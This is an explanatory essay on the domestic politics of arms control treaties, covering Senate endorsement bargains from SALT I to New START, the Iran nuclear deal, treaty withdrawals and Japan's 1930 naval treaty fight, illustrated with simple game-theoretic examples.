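The hawk and the dove both gain if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the hawk would have preferred no treaty, but the dove still gains slightly because the treaty provides a reason to make cuts the dove wanted anyway.

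Suppose the pivotal legislator has the hawk's preferences and sees only a one-in-four chance that the rival will comply. The treaty is then worth 0.25 × 1.50 + 0.75 × 1.35 = 1.39 on average to the legislator, slightly less than the 1.40 from having no treaty. A dove president would sign whether or not the rival was going to comply, so the legislator learns nothing from the signature and votes no. The legislator would vote yes if a president with the hawk's preferences signed, because that president would sign only if the rival was going to comply. A legislator who put the chance of compliance above one in three would accept the treaty from either president.

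A dove could propose cuts small enough to satisfy the endorser, or propose deeper cuts and risk losing the vote. If the dove proposes deeper cuts, the pivotal legislator must reject some sound treaties, because a dove who expected every treaty to pass would also sign unsafe ones.

### Why a bought endorsement still means something

An endorser who knows whether a treaty is safe could reassure the pivotal legislator. But legislators who specialize in defense tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and some don't belong to the president's party. They may want something in return for supporting even a safe treaty, and it isn't obvious why anyone should believe an endorsement that the president won through concessions. Kreps and colleagues answer that an endorser would demand more in return for supporting an unsafe treaty.

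Suppose the endorser has the hawk's preferences and also gains 0.15 when the president's treaty fails, because the president belongs to the other party. Defeating the treaty is then worth 1.40 + 0.15 = 1.55 to the endorser.

| | Value of the treaty to the endorser | Payment the endorser needs | The dove's gain before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will comply | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The rival will cheat | 1.35 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

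A legislator who sees the endorser settle for 0.05 can conclude that the treaty is safe, even though everyone knows about the payment. The president still gains 0.05 after paying 0.05 for the endorsement of a safe treaty, but would lose heavily by paying 0.20 for the endorsement of an unsafe one.

This works only if the other legislators can see what the endorser received. If the president could pay in secret, they could not tell an endorsement that cost 0.20 from one that cost 0.05. The endorser must also care about the country's security, because an endorsement from someone who would support any treaty in exchange for a new dam in their home state provides no information about the rival.

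In principle, an endorser could ask for anything they value in return for support. But Kreps and colleagues expect endorsers of an arms treaty to get military programs, since a senator who has to argue that the country will remain safe can't easily do so after accepting an unrelated favor. Treaties usually cover only certain weapons, which leaves both countries free to spend more on others, so increases elsewhere offset part of what a dove cuts.

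Paying the pivotal legislator directly would cost more. The legislator doesn't know whether the treaty is safe, so to show that it is, the president would have to offer more than a president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to pay.

### The Joint Chiefs and SALT I

Even Republican presidents have to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, because senators look to them to judge whether a treaty is safe. In 1995 the chairman, General John Shalikashvili, told the Foreign Relations Committee on the chiefs' behalf that START II was sound "by every military measure." Presidents can appoint chiefs who share their views. Kreps and colleagues consider the chiefs' support necessary for ratification but not always sufficient, and they define the premium as what a president gives beyond what it takes to win that support.

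Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff new weapons in return for their support of SALT I, the two agreements he signed in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites. The Interim Agreement restricted the building of new long-range missiles for five years, which left the Soviet Union with more missiles than the United States, though the American ones were better. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the chiefs made the demand at the last minute, and the White House agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway," and Nixon had asked for more Trident money before he concluded the agreements.

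Nixon did not seek a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, partly because the Joint Chiefs would not have supported one.

Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, was the Senate's leading hawk and had been a crucial endorser of the 1963 test ban. He wanted any future treaty to give the two countries equal numbers of weapons. According to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), the administration accepted this demand after Jackson dropped a tougher proposal, which included a threat to cancel the Interim Agreement if the Soviet Union began a huge buildup. The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 votes to 35 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*) and then approved the agreement.

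Nixon gave up little that he wanted to keep. His aide Alexander Haig expected trouble from the Republican right but observed that "they have nowhere else to go." The promise of equal numbers was a real concession, but it applied to the next treaty. A later president would have to honor it.

### SALT II

Jimmy Carter came into office promising to work toward the elimination of all nuclear weapons, and he canceled the B-1 bomber that Nixon had offered the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance later said the cancellation hurt Carter politically, because opponents took it as evidence that he was soft on defense. Two days after the 1978 midterm elections, Madeleine Albright, then a White House aide, reported that the administration had to keep all its existing votes for a new treaty and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

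Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. By the time the Senate held hearings, he had secured the Joint Chiefs' support through what an anonymous Pentagon official called a "silent bargaining process." He still needed an endorser. The administration had tried to please Jackson by putting his protégé, General Edward Rowny, on the negotiating team, but Rowny resigned just before the signing and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaties, but he was planning to run for president and came out against SALT II on June 27.

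That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia whom colleagues trusted on military questions. Nunn offered to support the treaty in return for a larger defense budget. In August, he and two colleagues asked for growth of at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation, while Carter had requested 3 percent. After five years, annual growth of 5 percent would leave the budget about 10 percent larger than growth of 3 percent.

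Carter thought Nunn's tactic legitimate but disliked the demand, which exceeded what the Pentagon had asked for. Meeting it could also lose him other senators' votes. Three senators had written to him in March, urging him not to violate the spirit of the treaty by building up weapons it didn't cover. He agreed to part of the increase in October and announced on December 12 that defense spending would grow by about 4 percent. Five days later, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him that America's military position was still slipping.

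Meanwhile, confidence in the Soviet Union was falling. In August, news broke of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which delayed the hearings. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty in November, by 9 votes to 6. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration. In the numerical example, what the endorser demands rises from 0.05 to 0.20 when the rival looks certain to cheat, which is more than the treaty is worth to the president.

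Kreps and colleagues treat SALT II as a near success. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who concludes that the Senate would have approved it in the second half of August. That is hard to confirm, because Carter had not yet raised his offer in August, and Nunn remained dissatisfied after he did.

Nunn also doesn't fit the model well. Kreps and colleagues estimate senators' hawkishness from their general voting records, which place him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. In the model, an endorser that dovish would support a sound treaty without getting anything in return unless he had a partisan reason to oppose it, and Nunn had no such reason because he belonged to Carter's party. The most likely explanation is that a left–right score based on every kind of vote understates how hawkish Nunn was on defense.

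### The test ban of 1999

Clinton never got as close to Senate approval with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which he signed in 1996. It would have extended Kennedy's test ban to underground explosions. Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, led the campaign against it, and Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, arranged a quick vote in October 1999.

The timetable and the limit on amendments made it hard to bargain for votes. According to the Arms Control Association, each party's leaders could propose only one amendment to the resolution, so the administration could not add conditions to satisfy individual senators. Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, called the 1999 procedure "hit and run." The White House complained that, by contrast, the Foreign Relations Committee had held 23 days of hearings on Reagan's missile treaty and the full Senate had debated it for nine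 more.

On October 13, the treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) shows four Republicans voting yes. The Republicans who might have reassured their colleagues voted no, including John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, Richard Lugar and John McCain. All three had voted for START II under the same president. Clinton therefore had no hawk endorsing the treaty, but it isn't clear that he could have won one over. Even if he had, that senator would have had to bring along 18 others for the treaty to pass.

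The defeat also shows that the model leaves out control of the schedule. In the model, the president can offer a package before anyone votes. In the Senate, the majority leader largely controls the schedule, and a leader who opposes the treaty can force a vote before the president has time to make a deal.

### The Moscow Treaty and New START

George W. Bush had no such difficulty with the Moscow Treaty. He and Vladimir Putin agreed in May 2002 to cut their countries' deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each within a decade. The treaty had no inspection system of its own and relied on START I's. John Kerry, a Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered." The Senate rejected his proposal for stronger verification, 50 votes to 45. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) records that the treaty then passed 95–0, with Kerry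 and Kyl both in favor. Democrats who wanted more arms control preferred a weak treaty to none, and Republicans trusted Bush.

The Obama administration expected the Senate to treat New START much as it had treated the Moscow Treaty. New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads was lower, but the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it carried, so by some calculations the Moscow Treaty had made deeper cuts. The main difference was that START I's inspections had expired, so New START needed new ones, which gave senators more to examine.

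Obama needed the votes of at least nine Republicans. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in the White House, told Kreps that Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but they doubted Obama had made the best deal he could. Senator Jeff Sessions, a Republican, argued that someone who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons would be a poor arms negotiator. Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia had given senators further reason for doubt.

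Republicans effectively left the bargaining to Kyl, and administration officials contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted New START in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernize nuclear weapons and the facilities that maintain them. After Republicans gained six Senate seats in November, a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up." Obama added $4.1 billion that month, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years. On November 16, Kyl announced that he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty that year.

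Obama went ahead without Kyl and kept the spending promises. He instead won the endorsement of Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who, like Kyl, was more conservative than the pivotal senator. The administration also sought support outside the Senate. Five former Republican secretaries of state endorsed the treaty, as did James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. The Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, describes Schlesinger as a hawk who had opposed other treaties.

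The Senate approved New START on December 22 by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans and every Democrat who voted supported it, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298*. New START was the first arms treaty with Russia since the Soviet collapse that a Democratic administration had both negotiated and gotten through the Senate.

In the model, a payment large enough to satisfy the endorser always produces an endorsement, and the president pays only if the treaty passes. Kyl got much of what he wanted but still voted against the treaty. The money may have helped anyway, because it gave other Republicans a reason to vote yes. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee had said of Kyl that "when he talks, we listen," but Alexander voted for it. Obama's promises seem to have worked more as an offer to any willing Republican than as payment for Kyl's endorsement.

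### How polarization raises the price

As the parties move apart, a Democratic president becomes more dovish relative to the pivotal senator, and Republicans gain more from the president's failure. Both changes increase what an endorser demands in return for support. In the numerical example, the endorser gained 0.15 from a defeat and demanded 0.05 to support a sound treaty. If the gain from a defeat rises to 0.25, the endorser demands 0.15. The dove gains only 0.10 from the treaty, so would rather give it up, even though it is safe and would benefit the country.

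The votes fit this account. In 1963, 25 of the 33 Republicans who voted supported Kennedy's treaty, compared with 13 of 39 for Obama's New START. After that vote, Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* quoted the analysts Nikolai Sokov and Miles Pomper, who wrote that arms control had become "fair game in domestic politics."

There is some dispute about how much of this is due to partisanship. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) rejects the common view that resistance to New START was exceptional and a product of party politics. But it argues that holding the vote after the midterm elections gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to break with their party.

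Kreps and colleagues argue that partisanship and hawkishness are hard to tell apart because either can make a senator reject the same treaty. Their formula allows an exception for the treaty that halves both countries' effort. That treaty keeps the balance at two to one and frees 0.10 of America's resources for other uses, so everyone gains the same amount, however hawkish they are. A senator who was sure the rival would comply and still opposed such a treaty would need a motive other than hawkishness. In practice, senators are never sure of compliance, and treaties seldom keep the balance exactly the same.

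Polarization may even preserve the doves' reputation. Voters notice a treaty more than the spending that got it through the Senate, so a Democratic president can look like a disarmer while paying for new weapons. A president who finds that spending too high has a reason to use an executive agreement, which does not need a two-thirds Senate vote.

### What the model leaves out

Kreps and colleagues treat the foreign government as passive, offering a fixed concession and accepting any treaty in which the United States cuts by some minimum amount. By Schelling's reasoning, a dovish president should be able to get better terms from Moscow by pointing to a hawkish Senate, and would then have to concede less at home. Kreps and colleagues accept this but reply that an endorser can't credibly promise not to ask for more once the president has signed. In Melnick and Smith's model, by contrast, the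 foreign government adjusts its demands to the leader it faces.

A foreign government might also object to the side payments. Suppose the United States cuts from 0.2 to 0.1 under the treaty but adds 0.05 in weapons outside it to satisfy an endorser. Its total effort would then be three times the rival's (0.15 against 0.05) instead of twice. A rival that anticipated this could refuse the treaty or build more weapons outside it too. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to Carter's or Obama's promises, perhaps because both governments expected a treaty to spur spending elsewhere. A rival with fewer weapons or less money might be more concerned.

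The evidence comes from two pairs of treaties. In each pair, the Republican president's treaty came first, when relations with Moscow were good. Nixon had just helped bring about détente, and Bush was working with Putin after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Carter and Obama needed Senate votes after relations had soured or suspicion had grown. Republicans might have resisted any president's treaty in 1979 or 2010, though McFaul's and Sessions's remarks indicate that Obama's own views added to the resistance.

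Nobody knows exactly how large the premium was in either case. Obama agreed that the nuclear arsenal needed modernizing and said the spending was more than he would have preferred, but a president trying to impress hawks has reason to exaggerate the sacrifice. The $4.1 billion he added in November 2010 is the easiest part to attribute to the ratification fight, but it is unknown how much of the original $80 billion he would have spent without a treaty.

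## Do legislatures and elections make a country's promises more reliable?

One reason for a president to make concessions to the Senate is that a treaty may outlast the presidency. A rival that gives up missiles wants to know whether the next American president will keep the bargain. Legislatures and voters can hold a leader to a promise, but voters can also replace that leader with someone who campaigned against it. In March 2004, Spanish voters elected José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, who had promised to bring home Spain's 1,300 soldiers in Iraq and did so in less than two months.

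### How accountability can make a promise believable

When a legislature votes on an agreement before other governments come to rely on it, the debate reveals who opposes the deal and how strongly, and members who vote yes become partly responsible for it. Leaders who promise first and ask the legislature later run a greater risk of failing to keep the promise. Harvard International Review's *Cashing in on Cooperation* notes that when the United States and European countries missed deadlines for complying with trade rulings, most of the cases required new legislation.

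Elections can also make promises more credible. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff 2002) models a government that wants higher tariffs than voters do, because protected industries reward it. Voters notice high prices but can't tell whether the government or the world economy caused them, so they sometimes throw out a leader who did nothing wrong. A trade agreement protects such a leader, because foreign partners will complain publicly if the government breaks it.

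Suppose voters in an economic slump think there is a 50 percent chance that the government's tariffs are to blame. If foreign partners in a trade agreement complain about 80 percent of violations and never complain without cause, their silence lowers that chance to about 17 percent. The leader has a better chance of reelection, and voters get lower tariffs. A dictator gains less from the agreement because voters can't remove him.

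In data on trade agreements since the Second World War, Mansfield and colleagues find that democracies were about twice as likely as autocracies to form one, and pairs of democracies were roughly four times as likely as pairs of autocracies. But these figures measure how often countries sign agreements, so they don't show how often countries keep them.

The argument is also weaker for arms control. Voters feel higher prices, but few would notice a few hundred extra warheads. Voters may also dismiss a complaint from Russia that they would take seriously from Canada.

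### When a new leader has different supporters

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) examines what happens to a country's commitments when a new leader depends on different groups for support than the last one did. It covers military alliances, votes in the United Nations General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. The data include countries with more than 500,000 people between 1919 and 2018 (Mattes 2023, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*).

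Such leaders changed policy more in all four areas, although for sanctions the pattern appears only when the United States, which rarely changes its sanctions, is excluded. Except in trade, democracies were at least as steady as other countries and often steadier. In two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001, a change in a leader's supporters made non-democracies more likely to abandon an alliance early but had no effect on democracies.

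Mattes gives two reasons for this. First, democratic leaders need broad support, so their supporters overlap with their predecessors'. If two successive leaders each rely on 55 percent of the population, at least 10 percent must have supported both, while two dictators who each rely on 5 percent may have no supporters in common. Second, legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct a democratic leader who wants to break a commitment. A South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member.

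Leeds and Savun (2007), in *Terminating Alliances*, reach a similar conclusion by studying alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Countries were more likely to break an alliance after a shift in power, a change in their own political institutions or a new alliance with another country. After accounting for these changes, democracies were less likely to violate an alliance's terms.

These results may not extend to arms treaties, because nuclear rivals have less reason than allies to help each other keep a promise. They are also averages over many countries and decades, while a government bargaining with Washington needs to know how reliable the United States is now. Mattes worries that polarization could weaken the pattern, especially if each party wants to undo what the other has done. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds says that Brexit and Trump's first-term reversals may prove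 exceptions. On January 7, 2026, Trump withdrew the United States from more than 60 further agreements and organizations, according to Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026).

### Bargaining with the next election in mind

Negotiators who expect a change of government can try to write a deal that will survive it. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) models a foreign government that offers concessions to a home government in return for joining a project. One home party is friendlier to the project than the other, but neither would join without concessions. After an election, events make the project more or less attractive to everyone at home. The two governments can then renegotiate, and the old terms stand unless both accept new ones or the home government leaves.

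Suppose the project is worth 20 points to the foreign government, −5 to the friendly party and −15 to the hostile party. The governments sign a deal that gives the home country 10 points. Later events can change the project's value at home by anything from −20 to +20, with every change in that range equally likely.

| After the election | Friendly party in office | Hostile party in office |
|---|---|---|
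| The deal stands as signed | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| The governments renegotiate it | 25% | 25% |
| The deal ends | 12.5% | 37.5% |

A home government can win better terms only if it would otherwise leave the deal, because the foreign government can safely ignore any other demand. A deal that gives the home country more is therefore less likely to be renegotiated. If the original deal had given it 15 points instead of 10, the chance of renegotiation would fall to 12.5 percent under either party. The chance that the deal ends would stay the same, because a deal ends only when no terms could satisfy both governments.

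The terms also affect the election. Voters want a government that will extract more from the foreigners, but they don't want one that will wreck a project they value. In the model, a voter prefers the hostile party if the project's value to that voter is below

(F + H)/2 + (V − s)

F and H are the project's values to the friendly and hostile parties, here −5 and −15. V is its value to the foreign government, and s is the benefit the home country already has, so a tougher government might still extract V − s. Suppose the middle voter's value could be anywhere from −20 to 20, with every value equally likely.

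| Benefit agreed before the election | Hostile party is preferred below | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| No deal (0) | 10 | 75% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 15 | −5 | 37.5% |

A hostile incumbent who negotiates good terms makes the friendly party more attractive to voters. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that such a leader may refuse a deal that would benefit both countries, especially when an election is near. A friendly incumbent has the opposite incentive and may sign a deal whose immediate drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The foreign government may offer that incumbent more than the minimum, because it too wants the friendly party to win.

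These effects depend on voters responding to the deal. When Buisseret and Bernhardt assume that the agreement does not affect the vote, uncertainty about the next government does not change whether the two sides sign.

The model can also reverse the Schelling conjecture, which holds that a more hostile legislature forces the foreign government to concede more. A more hostile opposition party may frighten voters and become less likely to win, which would give the foreign government less reason to help the incumbent with generous terms. In the example, if the hostile party's value for the project fell from −15 to −19, its chance of winning after a 10-point deal would drop from 50 to 45 percent. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that the reversal happens only under certain conditions, because a more hostile party would also do more damage if it won.

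Some research has found that the International Monetary Fund demanded milder labor reforms in exchange for loans negotiated within six months of an election. This is consistent with the idea that a foreign negotiator may help a government through an election. But Harvard International Review also describes trade negotiators holding back concessions until they know who has won. In 2013, European governments postponed new limits on car emissions before a German election and adopted them soon after Angela Merkel was reelected. Most nuclear agreements attract too little attention for their terms to change many votes, so this reasoning applies better to a prominent and divisive agreement than to a technical one.

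Electoral motives can also weaken the agreement itself. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) try to explain why most environmental agreements lack effective enforcement. If penalties were strong enough to make any government comply, voters who cared about the environment would have less reason to prefer one party over another. An incumbent can therefore gain from a weak treaty that only its own party would honor.

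### Ways around the Senate

A president who can't get 67 senators to approve a treaty has several alternatives. They are quicker, but most give Congress less responsibility for the result.

| Form | Approval at home | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | New START |
| Executive agreement approved by law | Majorities in both chambers | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 |
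| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | No vote | US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea, 1972 |
| Political commitment, not legally binding | No vote | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |
| Parallel unilateral steps | No vote | Withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |

The president has less choice in arms control than the table implies. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for an obligation to limit American forces in a militarily significant way. A political commitment avoids this requirement because it isn't legally binding, but that also means a later president can drop it without breaking international law.

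Countries can reduce their nuclear weapons faster through parallel steps than through a treaty. On September 27, 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. By contrast, the START I treaty had taken nine years to negotiate. But the 1991 announcements gave neither side a right to inspect what the other had done, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

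Informal restraint can last for years. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly observed the limits in SALT II until 1986, although the Senate never voted on the treaty. As a candidate, Reagan had called it fatally flawed, but for several years as president he evidently preferred its limits to an unrestricted Soviet buildup.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement with Iran shows that a leader can achieve a lot without a treaty vote, but that a successor can easily undo it. American and Iranian officials prepared for the negotiations in secret talks in Oman. The full negotiations also included Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the European Union. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. Inspectors would check that Iran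 kept to these limits. In return, Iran would get relief from sanctions.

President Barack Obama had little hope of winning the two-thirds Senate vote needed to approve the Iran nuclear deal as a treaty, because Republicans had controlled the Senate since January 2015. His secretary of state, John Kerry, told a House committee that it had become impossible to get a treaty through the Senate. The administration treated the deal as a set of political commitments, and nobody signed it.

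On March 9, 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton of Arkansas published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" an agreement Congress had not approved. They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of the senators would remain. In Putnam's model, the chief negotiator normally controls the link between the domestic and international negotiations, but these senators addressed the foreign government directly.

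The letter could have helped Obama by showing Tehran how hostile Congress was to further concessions. But it also lowered the value of what he was offering. Suppose relief from sanctions was worth 10 points a year to Iran, or 150 over 15 years. If Iran thought there was an even chance that relief would end after two years, the offer was worth only 85 on average (0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 20). Iran would have reason to concede less or to demand more of its benefits early. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda, and the governments announced the deal on July 14.

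Congress had meanwhile given itself a vote on the agreement. Bob Corker, who had endorsed New START and did not sign Cotton's letter, sponsored a law that required Obama to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress for review. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1. During the review, which in this case took 60 days, Obama could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto it, and opponents would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

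| To put the Iran deal into effect | Senators needed in favor, if all 100 vote |
|---|---|
| As a treaty | 67 |
| Under the review law, by blocking a vote on disapproval | 41 |
| Under the review law, by sustaining a veto | 34 |

Forty-two senators supported Obama on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. On September 10, opponents won 58 votes to end debate on a resolution disapproving the deal, two fewer than they needed, so the resolution never reached Obama. The next day, the House rejected a motion to approve the deal by 269 votes to 162. The deal took effect even though majorities in both chambers opposed it. As a treaty, it would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, 25 more than it had.

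Obama's method enlarged the American win-set while he was president, but it did not build the support that would have made the agreement awkward for a Republican successor to abandon. In May 2018, Donald Trump left the deal and reimposed sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. By November 2026, the two countries had settled into "a frozen war of rival blockades" around the Strait of Hormuz, as Croucher (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*.

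The American exit doesn't fit either of Putnam's two kinds of defection well. Obama had kept his promise, and ratification had not failed. The United States chose to defect, but only after its chief negotiator had changed.

### Did Senate approval protect the ABM and INF treaties?

Large Senate majorities approved both the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and Reagan's 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). Later presidents withdrew from both without asking the Senate.

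| Agreement | Approval | US notice or exit | How long the US took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 88–2 in the Senate | George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 | Almost 30 years |
| INF Treaty | 93–5 in the Senate | Trump gave notice in February 2019 | 31 years |
| Iran deal | Opponents failed to block it | Trump left in May 2018 | A little over 2 years after it took effect |

Each treaty allowed a country to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. When 32 members of the House challenged Bush's withdrawal in court, a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether Bush had needed Congress's consent. Lawfare describes the president's power to end a Senate-approved treaty as a long-standing and unresolved constitutional question, but in practice a president who wants to leave can do so.

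The ABM and INF treaties lasted far longer than the Iran deal, but Senate approval may not be the reason. Both parties supported the treaties when they were new, while most of Congress opposed the Iran deal from the start. That broad support may have produced the Senate votes and also made later presidents reluctant to leave. The withdrawals had different causes, too. Bush wanted to build missile defenses that the ABM Treaty prohibited. Trump's withdrawal from the INF Treaty had more to do with Russia's reported cheating than with a change of president. He accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, an accusation the Obama administration had already made in 2014.

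Congress can try to stop a president from leaving a treaty. In 2019, it required the president to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory. The Trump administration gave notice in 2020 without complying. Congress has had more success with NATO. Mattes partly credits Congress's overwhelming votes of support for the alliance with keeping the United States in it during Trump's first term. A law passed in 2023, which no president has tested, now bars a president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

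Leaving a treaty can damage other agreements. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II the day after the ABM Treaty ended, so the cuts that senators had approved in 1996 never took effect. This fits a wider pattern in United Nations treaty records. *Treaty Withdrawal and the Development of International Law* (Schmidt, 2024) finds that a withdrawal speeds up reform of the treaty a country leaves but slows reform of similar treaties with similar members, and that the second effect is larger. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) studies 488 exits since 1914 and finds that leaving typically harms the country that leaves and is often temporary. That prospect may deter some leaders, but it evidently didn't deter Bush or Trump.

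### What remains after New START

New START survived Trump's first term, and in February 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years. The treaty allowed one such extension, so Biden did not need another Senate vote. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation and refused inspections but said it would keep to the numerical limits. When the extension ran out on February 5, 2026, Trump could end American participation by doing nothing. Senate approval does not prevent this, because a treaty with an end date lapses unless a later leader acts.

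Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two governments discussed a future agreement. Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and Moscow saw little point in making new proposals.

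Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva blamed Washington for the lapse of New START, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By late September, a Kremlin spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Both statements served Russia's interest in looking like the more willing partner.

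Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at their Shenzhen summit in November, but it has no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with their joint declaration. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the summit "a historic embarrassment." Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, so any treaty from the dialogue would need many Democratic votes.

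Even without a treaty, either government may decide that a larger arsenal isn't worth the money or the rival's likely response. But each can change its mind without breaking a promise, and neither has inspectors at the other's bases to give early warning of a buildup.

### Secrecy and the right to be consulted

Leaders can also make agreement easier by keeping the talks private. In public talks, negotiators may refuse to make a concession they think is wise, because voters take toughness as proof of loyalty. If both sides do this, the talks can fail even though a compromise would have suited both sides' voters. In private, negotiators can trade concessions and later defend the whole package.

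But secrecy also makes it harder for voters to tell whether a concession served the country or only the leader. Closed talks are therefore most useful when voters already trust the negotiator, and most dangerous when the leader's interests differ from the voters'. Dovish presidents have the most to fear from publicity, but hawks are the least likely to trust what those presidents agreed in private.

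The secret channel in Oman let American and Iranian officials explore a compromise before opponents in either country could organize against it, and it helped produce an interim agreement in November 2013. It also gave critics in Congress a reason to suspect that they had not heard everything. Their suspicion grew in 2015, when they learned of confidential arrangements between Iran and the international inspectors whose text the administration could not show them.

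Critics of such secrecy also object on principle. Legislators represent the people who will live with an agreement, but by the time they see a finished text they can usually only accept or reject it, and if the president avoids a vote they can't do even that. Excluding them is also risky in practice, because legislators who had no part in making a deal have little reason to defend it under the next president.

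A government can negotiate in private and still publish the full agreement and give legislators enough time to examine it before they vote. It can also let a few legislators follow the talks. In 1985, the Senate created an Arms Control Observer Group, whose members traveled to Geneva and met the American and Soviet negotiators. Observers can warn a president early about terms that would fail in the Senate, but a senator who opposes any agreement can use the same access to prepare the case against it.

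## Who has to approve a deal in a state without competitive elections?

A leader who faces no competitive elections or hostile Senate may still be unable to sign whatever he likes. Putnam assumed, for example, that the Irish Republican Army would have used its power to influence the fate of any agreement between Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. He also cites the Japanese military's role in the fight over the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

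### Tokyo, 1930

Japan held elections, and Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi's party had just won one. But the armed forces answered to the emperor, and the cabinet had little control over them. The naval staff wanted at least 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers. The London compromise gave Japan about 60 percent, although the United States promised to build slowly enough to keep the actual ratio near 70 percent for several years.

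Hamaguchi's cabinet accepted these terms over the objections of Admiral Kanji Kato, the chief of the naval staff. The constitution made the emperor supreme commander but did not settle whether the cabinet or the military staffs should advise him on the size of the fleet. Kato's supporters and the opposition party accused the cabinet of violating the emperor's right of command. Kato resigned in June. The Privy Council, which examined treaties for the emperor, questioned the government over the summer and approved the treaty on October 1.

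Six weeks later, an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died of his wounds the following August. Over the next few years, officers who had opposed the treaty took control of the navy and pushed many of its supporters into retirement. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the older Washington naval treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement for the London treaty.

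Hamaguchi won the formal decision, but the treaty's opponents later prevailed. The treaty fight was only one cause of this, because the Depression and the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 also strengthened the military.

### Who can stop a deal

An autocrat's opponents can obstruct an agreement in several ways.

| Actor | Means of obstruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Withholding advice, information or obedience | Japan's naval staff, 1930 |
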